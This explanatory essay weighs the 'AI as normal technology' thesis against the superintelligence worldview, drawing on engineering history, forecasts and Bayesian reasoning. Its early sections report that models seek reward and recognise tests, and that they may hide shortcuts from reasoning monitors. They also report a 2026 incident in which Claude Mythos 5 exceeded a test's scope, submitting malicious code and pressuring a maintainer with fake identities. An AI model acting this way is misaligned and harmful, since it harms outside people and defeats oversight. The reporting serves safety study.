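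The experiment tested versions of o3 that customers never used, and safety training might have changed the result, though Højmark and colleagues suspect that standard methods may not be enough. The size of the effect also varied between tasks. In related tests, some models recognised that they were being tested and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see, which makes reward-seeking hard to measure.

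Training could also unintentionally make a model harder to monitor. Developers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut and leave it out of its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would then think the model's behaviour had improved. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among Anthropic's problems.

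### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had a serious failure in July 2026 while testing the hacking ability of AI agents. It asked the agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) counts 19 actions, across 10 of 122 runs, that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations.

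Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions across nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

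Mythos 5 behaved much like the shopping robot, pursuing an ordinary goal by means its users would never have approved. AISI also responded as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. It ended all the runs within about an hour of the alarm, and it is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. Defences outside the model limited the damage. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is very close to the engineering view.

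But the incident also casts doubt on the idea that AI systems earn their access. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit this judgement as capabilities advanced. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, AISI gave a new system the trust it had given older, less capable ones. Companies that replace their models every few months could easily make the same mistake.

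The safeguards were less independent and less reliable than the outcome suggests. AISI removed two layers with one decision when it chose to run the tests with open internet access and without filters. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so separate runs affected one another. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI detected it on 28 July through general security monitoring because it had no dedicated monitor for the test. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

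A lack of common sense doesn't explain the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A system can therefore answer ethical questions correctly and still act wrongly when carrying out a task.

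This also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept a bad excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, as one would expect if developers were fixing the fault. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning in one of the company's own earlier incidents. But it found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and it tentatively credits changes in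 training.

### Why the risk was low

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It gives three reasons rather than relying on any single safeguard. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or more occasional misalignment. Anthropic is less confident in the safeguards where they would matter most. If a model did have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

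Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

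The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work but made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed before publication.

Their reason for agreeing is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that capabilities will keep increasing but expect safeguards to keep AI under control. If the risk was low mainly because the models could not do enough harm, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore poor evidence that control without alignment works. The review doesn't rule out better safeguards, and Anthropic's August report lists things for its engineers to work on.

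*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. This is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers respond to visible failures. But Cotra also writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk that more capable AI will try to weaken people's control or take over, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught models to game them. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a part fails and how often its backup fails with it. Until AI developers can make similar estimates, they cannot reliably work out how many safeguards a system needs.

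## Where the ideas came from

Narayanan and Kapoor took the ideas of fail-safes, circuit breakers and backups from system safety, a branch of engineering decades older than today's AI. Most other parts of the thesis also have a history, some of which they acknowledge in the endnotes of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. People they don't cite published some of the same views long before them, but resemblance alone can't prove that they borrowed those views.

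### Engineered safety and expected accidents

On system safety, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 handbook chapter in which Roel Dobbe applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI. They do not cite Leveson herself. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen even though every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding had probably produced a signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it switched off the engines before the craft had landed.

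Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it. That supports putting safeguards outside the model, since a model that passes every test can still do harm once someone connects it to a bank account. But her research also showed that backups can fail together. In 1986 she and John Knight had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, and tested each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. The same can happen with AI safeguards that share a weakness.

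The sociologist Charles Perrow used the word "normal" to draw a much less comforting conclusion. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He called them normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

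Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power. Leveson considers him too pessimistic, since engineers can simplify a system or allow more time to react, for example by delaying an AI agent's payments for 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026 involved some of what worried Perrow, because runs that were supposed to be separate affected one another. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss which uses of AI might be too complex and fast-moving to make safe, though a company could easily create such a use by replacing a chain of clerks with a chain of agents.

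### Why inventions take so long to matter

Economists usually credit Joseph Schumpeter with the distinction between invention and innovation. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he argued that inventions have no economic importance until someone puts them into practice, and that doing so takes different abilities from inventing. He thought innovations arrive in bursts and ruin established firms, a process he later called "creative destruction". Narayanan and Kapoor, who never mention him, use a similar distinction to argue that change will be gradual.

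The later stages owe most to the sociologist Everett Rogers and his *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The essay doesn't name him either, but in a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they adapted their framework from "classic diffusion-of-innovations theory". In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan called diffusion theory well established.

Rogers built on a study of how 259 Iowa farmers adopted a new hybrid maize. The hybrid yielded about a fifth more than ordinary maize, yet its adoption took more than a decade, from 1928 to 1941. A few farmers tried it early, most followed once they had seen their neighbours' results, and a few held out. Rogers concluded that people adopt an innovation faster if it has a clear advantage, fits their existing habits, is simple and easy to try out, and has results that others can see.

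By these standards, a chatbot should spread quickly, since anyone can try it in a minute, while a system that reassigns work across a hospital should spread slowly. Rogers's theory therefore supports Scott Alexander's objections for AI like the chatbot and the thesis for AI like the hospital system, but it does not establish that AI as a whole will take decades to spread.

Economists have a better explanation of why the gains from a technology can lag behind its adoption. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines general purpose technologies by three features: many industries use them, they have room to keep improving, and they make research in those industries more productive. The third feature creates a coordination problem. A firm that makes hospital software hesitates to build on a model that may change next year, while the model's developer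 doesn't know what hospitals will need. If the two deal only as buyer and seller, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation from both. OpenAI's decision to send engineers to work with John Deere and its farmers looks like an attempt to avoid this problem.

Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, turned the idea into a model of growth with two phases. In the first, firms invest in what they need to use the new technology, and output and productivity grow slowly or fall. In the second, enough of those investments are in place for growth to pick up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a similar pattern as a "productivity J-curve". In a passage quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019), they stress that firms must make large investments that often go unmeasured, and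 rethink how they organise production.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite none of these models, though they do cite Paul David's history of factory electrification, which fits them well. The models help the thesis by explaining why AI could be important and still barely show up in productivity figures. But they also imply that we can't tell from weak figures whether a boom is two years away or twenty.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding directly influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), name him in their guide and thank him for comments on a draft. Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through ordinary work faster than rivals does more for a country's economic leadership than inventing it. According to a summary in (Roughly) Daily, faster diffusion is how the United States kept its lead over Japan. Ding attributes much of the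 difference in diffusion to education and training. In the World Bank slides, Kapoor and Narayanan accordingly advise governments to promote diffusion by investing in AI literacy, workforce training, open data and energy.

### Who decides what a technology does

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their belief in human choice partly from *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which they cite twice. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that better machines don't automatically make most people richer. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, output rose for decades before ordinary workers' wages rose much. The gains spread more widely after new industries began to need more workers and those workers gained political power.

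Acemoglu and Johnson also care about which technologies people develop, and want AI research to aim at helping workers instead of replacing them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the choice comes at deployment. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, developers have already made part of that choice before any school or hospital decides what to buy.

Sociologists had been arguing against technological determinism since the 1980s. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example. Daring young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and dangerous. Other people wanted something safer, and women in long skirts could hardly ride it. The low bicycle with air-filled tyres won because it came to suit several of these groups, and Pinch and Bijker argued that its technical merits alone could not explain its success.

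The historian Thomas Hughes studied early electricity networks and found that people could shape them fairly easily while they were young. Once companies, engineers and laws had come to depend on a network, it acquired what he called momentum and became harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people have many opportunities to shape AI's effects, but if Hughes is right, those opportunities shrink as diffusion proceeds, and slow diffusion would keep them open for longer.

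The essay's endnotes include none of these three. Narayanan and Kapoor do quote the sociologist Karen Levy at length, and they take from her their example of the truck driver whose job involves more than driving.

### People and their tools

The idea that tools are part of human intelligence has several well-known precursors, none of which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that when he tracked his working hours, he found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for instance by finding data or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals and judged the results.

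This is close to the division of labour in the thesis, except that Licklider expected it to end. He conceded that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future, and wrote that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. His view therefore supports the value of human–machine teams but not their permanence.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, described a person's language, tools, methods and training as a single system in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). To show how much the tool matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. He suggested that if all pencils were like that, people would write less and probably think differently. He also wanted his researchers to use their own inventions to build better ones, which is a form of recursive self-improvement that includes people in the process.

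The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for other people. Chalmers later set out the case for an intelligence explosion as an argument with explicit premises.

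However, they count the notebook as part of Otto's mind only because he always has it with him and trusts it automatically. This is awkward for the thesis because an AI system would most clearly be part of someone's mind if that person accepted its answers without question, but people can control AI only if they can reject what it tells them.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, come closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology, and use this distinction to examine Bostrom's case for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a slightly different distinction, between capability and power, since someone can have excellent tools and still lack permission to use them.

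### Earlier doubts about superintelligence

The critic of superintelligence whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite most is the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. When Narayanan and Mitchell spoke in public shortly before the essay came out, he told her how much he had learned from her work. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames decades of failed predictions on four mistakes:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
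- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when walking down a crowded street may be harder to automate than chess.
- They describe programs with words such as "learn" and "understand", or name a test "reading comprehension", and then believe the label.
- They think intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body, emotions or culture.

The third mistake resembles the problem of construct validity, and the first supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, also rejects such a scale. It cautions sceptics that if abilities don't rise together, a silly error on an easy task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

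Mitchell accuses Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the fourth mistake. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell replies that there is no good reason to think a machine could be that clever and still lack common sense, because the two are closely connected in people. A critic discussing *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* on an online forum calls the idea of embodied thought "very slippery", because AI agents trained by trial and error also perceive and act.

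Later events support the critic. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but language models now do it well. Claude Mythos 5 was skilled at hacking and carried out attacks that it could itself describe as harmful. Skill and good sense seem easier to separate in machines than Mitchell expected.

François Chollet, an AI engineer, anticipated more of the thesis than Mitchell did, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't cite him. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. In the quoted passages, Chollet argues that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and its tools, that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without an explosion, and that when one part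 of a system improves, the others become bottlenecks.

Chollet also appeals to a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, and concludes that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answers with a coin that may be biased. An old rule for predicting the next toss, after *M* heads and *N* tails, puts the chance of heads at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

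After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. It gradually learns any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. It gains nothing if the tosses have no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns. This is a good reply to Chollet's theorem, but it does not address the argument about bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He supposes that progress might speed up by only 50 times. Ajeya Cotra's square-root rule for research labour would give about 32 times, before allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. On either figure, bottlenecks remove most of the speed-up, but progress is still more than 30 times faster.

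Chollet still wanted to measure intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and how much experience it has had. A program that masters one game after millions of practice matches may therefore have great skill but little intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor find the concept of intelligence less useful than Chollet does.

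The economist Robin Hanson made another version of the argument in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI project might outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations that organisations copy and trade, so one team would struggle to pull far ahead. But he thought widely shared progress could still be very fast. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of computer-simulated human minds that doubles in size about every month.

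Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) similarly accepts rapid progress but rejects the usual picture of a single powerful agent. Drexler describes many AI services, each with a limited task, including services that design other services. People could then automate AI research without building a single system with its own long-term goals. His view of control supports the thesis, but he thinks superintelligent services are possible, so his work doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is incoherent.

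### From "AI Snake Oil" to the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor began with AI that didn't work. In 2019, Narayanan gave a talk at MIT on "AI snake oil", about companies that sold software to predict which job applicants would do well or which defendants would reoffend. A 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's later claim about irreducible error. In the study, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades from detailed data on thousands of American families. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This suggests a limit on what anyone could predict from those data, but not on what an AI could predict with better data or about other subjects, such as elections.

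Their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, is less dismissive of AI than its title suggests. In Jotwell, Paul Ohm calls it "two books in one" because it criticizes predictive software but is surprisingly optimistic about generative AI. In its fifth chapter, he finds an "inchoate form" of the thesis's two main arguments, about slow timelines and premature safety laws. The ladder of generality also appears in the book.

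Narayanan and Kapoor developed other parts of the thesis in shorter articles. In June 2023 they wrote that licensing AI developers would be neither feasible nor effective, an argument that became their case against nonproliferation. In 2024 they made three claims that reappear in the essay: that safety is not a property of a model, that AI companies were turning from "creating gods" to building products, and that estimates of existential risk were too unreliable to guide policy.

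The paper's policy section draws on two legal scholars, Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who in 2017 compared four ways to govern new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience apply mainly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience but point out that a society has to prepare for it in advance. They also draw on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from damage that accumulates until society breaks down. They share her interest in gradual harm but blame it mainly on ordinary capitalism and doubt that it would threaten human survival.

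Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many people already held some version of their view but had not spelled it out because it seemed obvious. They say they aim to put "normalist thinking on firmer intellectual footing". They combined mostly existing ideas in a new way. Mitchell and Chollet mostly doubted that machines would become so capable so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that capabilities would keep rising and focused on deployment, which let them use the same chain of steps to explain slow economic change and to decide where safeguards belong.

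But the two uses need separate evidence. Rogers studied farmers who could choose whether to adopt a new seed, and Ding studied how technologies make countries rich. Neither studied machines that might resist control, so the decades factories took to electrify are very weak evidence about whether a company can contain an AI agent.

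## How the two worldviews differ in their premises

People who think the slow electrification of factories is a good guide to AI will interpret AI news differently from people who think it is irrelevant. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor trace such disagreements to worldviews, which they describe as bundles of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods of finding things out, predictions and possibly values. These parts support one another, so someone steeped in one worldview may not realise that a coherent alternative exists.

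The table compares the two views part by part, and the last column gives the premise each disagreement mainly depends on. The entries for the superintelligence worldview mostly follow the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

| Part | Thesis | Superintelligence worldview | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, so it should spread as they did | AI can take over invention itself, which no earlier technology could | Whether past technologies are the right comparison |
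| Vocabulary | Capability, power, diffusion | Intelligence, superintelligence, AGI | Whether great capability brings power with it |
| Readings of evidence | Most people use AI too lightly for its spread to count as rapid | AI appears to be spreading faster than any earlier technology | Whether typical or aggressive adopters set the pace |
| Epistemic tools | History, and separate measures of methods, products and use | Trends, probabilities and dated scenarios | Whether a rough number is better than none |
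| Predictions | Change takes decades and people stay in control | AI begins to improve itself within years, and people may lose control | Whether people can block the arrow from capability to power, or only the one from power to loss of control |
| Values | A government should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people reject | People owe their children protection even from unproven dangers | Which mistake would be worse |

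Some people who hold the superintelligence worldview are more pessimistic than the table suggests. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the position of the research institute MIRI. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that these would very probably be the wrong goals. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this argument whatever the system's goals, because they think people can keep it from gaining that much power.

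Both sides argue from history. Bensinger and colleagues point out that once people automate a computational task, machines usually come to do it far better than humans. In the board game Go, AI advanced in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor look instead at how long societies took to absorb new machines. These patterns are compatible unless AI can also reorganise the institutions that use it. For example, AI could overtake doctors at diagnosis in a year, and hospitals could still take thirty years to reorganise.

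### Putting a number on catastrophe

The sharpest dispute over method is whether to base AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Many people in AI safety compare policies by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither a reference class of similar past events nor a precise model for calculating the probabilities.

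Suppose a licensing law would do 1 unit of harm to society but prevent any AI catastrophe, which would do 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the law prevents 10 units of harm on average and is worth passing, but if the chance is 0.01%, it prevents only 0.1 and is not. Forecasters often disagree by that much, so whether the law seems worth passing can depend on which forecaster policymakers trust.

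The other numbers are no more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when a government restricts AI. They also think that limiting access to powerful AI might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case the restriction's benefit could be negative. And some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would rule out all future lives, so for them even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else.

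Even one expert's figures can be hard for a minister to plan with. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton telling an interviewer that 10% over the next 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and also putting the existential threat at more than 50%. The two statements may be compatible, since he gave no period for the second.

The AI Futures Project replies that this standard would rule out far too much. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with AI catastrophe. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The base rate is one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but nobody would keep using it if a president announced an attack on live television. No one has a precise model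 of how AI might erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take that danger seriously.

This is a good argument against waiting for well-grounded probabilities, but it doesn't make the estimates of AI catastrophe any better. A government can still use rough numbers by working out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a law to be worth passing. In the example, that threshold is 0.1%. A minister who rejects the law is assuming the chance is lower, even if she never writes a number down.

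Narayanan and Kapoor make bets of this kind too. They recommend cautiously promoting open models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also make a claim about probability when they call their forecast the median outcome, since this means that events are about as likely to turn out more extreme than they forecast as less extreme.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, instead of weighing probabilities. This works well where the two camps agree. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project wants transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and it calls them "maybe 75% allies".

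In the remaining cases, a policy that helps under one view harms under the other, and values matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government loses legitimacy if it limits freedom because of a controversial belief about AI. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against biased AI, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns, would meet that standard. It adds that if superintelligence is decades away, today's children will have to deal with it, and leaving them unprepared would be a betrayal.

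The historian Nils Gilman (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy* that society more broadly has no agreed standard for what justifies believing a claim about the future. The argument over probabilities fits his description, because the two camps disagree about both the probabilities and what would count as a good reason for them.

### Dates and scenarios

The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2027, and they answer that it will differ little from 2025. When the team asks about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a scenario and say the exercise makes sense only within the superintelligence worldview.

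"AI as Normal Technology" declines to date the consequences of AI progress because it rejects technological determinism. A forecaster can date those consequences by extending the trend in AI progress only if that progress drives events, not if the consequences depend on what legislators, managers and voters decide.

The AI Futures Project finds this frustrating because it cannot tell how much time Narayanan and Kapoor think there is. The group guesses that they mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which began long before electrification. It argues that even a distant crisis can justify early action. Doctors could have slowed the spread of antibiotic resistance, for instance, by prescribing fewer antibiotics decades ago.

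Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a detailed story about 2045 would almost certainly be wrong, but a scenario can be useful without being a prediction. Military planners write several incompatible scenarios to find out which plans would work in more than one future. Dates also let other people check a forecaster's work, and a forecast of "decades" is very hard to check after eighteen months.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

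Some forecasters made numerical predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
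| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

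Superforecasters and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everybody expected. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. It did so in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

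*AI 2027* did comparatively well. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, though revenue has grown faster. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

People who extended recent trends predicted AI capabilities better than people who expected a return to normal. This counts in favour of the superintelligence camp's methods, but it doesn't validate their estimates of catastrophe, because nobody can score those in the same way.

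The revenue and workplace figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis less well than the benchmark scores do, because they concern adoption, which the two expect to be slow. But 5.7% of tasks is still a small share, and a few heavy users can generate a lot of revenue. The result in the last row favours the thesis, though Todd also predicted this result while giving AGI a significant chance of arriving by 2030.

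### Why the same evidence may not bring agreement

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how far such results should change someone's mind. Let H be the claim that the superintelligence worldview is right, and suppose for simplicity that the thesis is the only alternative. For a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(H) is the probability a person gives to H before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

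Suppose the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who gives H a 10% chance moves from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. Someone who gives it a 90% chance moves from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but one still thinks H is probably false and the other is nearly certain it is true. More evidence of the same strength brings them together slowly.

| Independent pieces of evidence | Person who starts at 10% | Person who starts at 90% |
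|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 96% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.9% |

Pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent, and many of Todd's are not. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his early forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Several benchmarks that beat expectations because the faster trend continued are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one.

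If the evidence is equally likely under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. The lack of large effects on GDP and employment so far comes close to this case. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it, but so did Todd and most other forecasters, so it supports the thesis less than it might seem to.

People can even move further apart if they disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose the person at 90% thinks a new survey of AI use shows rapid adoption and is three times more likely under H. The person at 10% sees how few hours people spend with AI and thinks the survey is three times more likely under the thesis. They end up at about 96% and 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar in the debate over how fast AI is spreading, where each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

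Some of the most important evidence is also private. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better algorithms alone. AI companies hold the data that would settle the question, and the episode includes the case for making it public. Until the data is public, outsiders have to rely more on their prior beliefs.

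### Should a breakthrough count against the thesis?

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if a breakthrough were announced the next day, it should not make anyone more sceptical of their views. In Bayesian terms, they claimed a likelihood ratio of 1. The advice is sound as a warning against overreacting to a single product, such as GPT-5.

"AI as Normal Technology" allows for AI to improve at any speed, while proponents of the superintelligence worldview specifically expected very rapid improvement. A run of breakthroughs would be consistent with both views, but it would favour the superintelligence worldview, because predicting an event is different from allowing for it. Similarly, if one friend says a train will arrive between 3:00 and 3:10 and another says only that it will come today, an arrival at 3:05 proves neither wrong but gives more reason to trust the first friend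 about trains.

This holds even for results that almost nobody expected. If a supporter of the superintelligence worldview gave the mathematical results of 2026 a 6% chance and a supporter of the thesis gave them 2%, the ratio would still be 3. Nobody knows the true figures, because Narayanan and Kapoor published no such forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so breakthroughs cannot all be neutral evidence. News that makes self-improvement more likely should therefore make readers somewhat more doubtful of the thesis, unless it also contains something reassuring. METR's finding that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic is news of this kind, whereas a higher exam score hardly changes how likely self-improvement is.

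### Can a worldview be wrong?

In a conversation hosted by the Internet Archive, Kapoor said that he and Narayanan had the unconventional goal of conveying a way of thinking about AI, not just predictions or prescriptions. The essay warns that empirical evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the camps. A critic could reasonably suspect that calling the thesis a worldview is a way to avoid refutation.

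The lack of dates makes the thesis hard to refute, much more than the label "normal technology" does, since Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion. If AI transforms the economy in eight years instead of several decades, they will be wrong, but critics will have to wait most of those eight years to show it. They also say that parts of the framework may need revision beyond a certain horizon, but they don't give a year for it.

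The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that researchers always protect their central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around them. He judged a research programme by whether these adjustments led to successful new predictions or only explained away failures. By that standard, it is a bad sign for the thesis that Narayanan now defends it only "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives.

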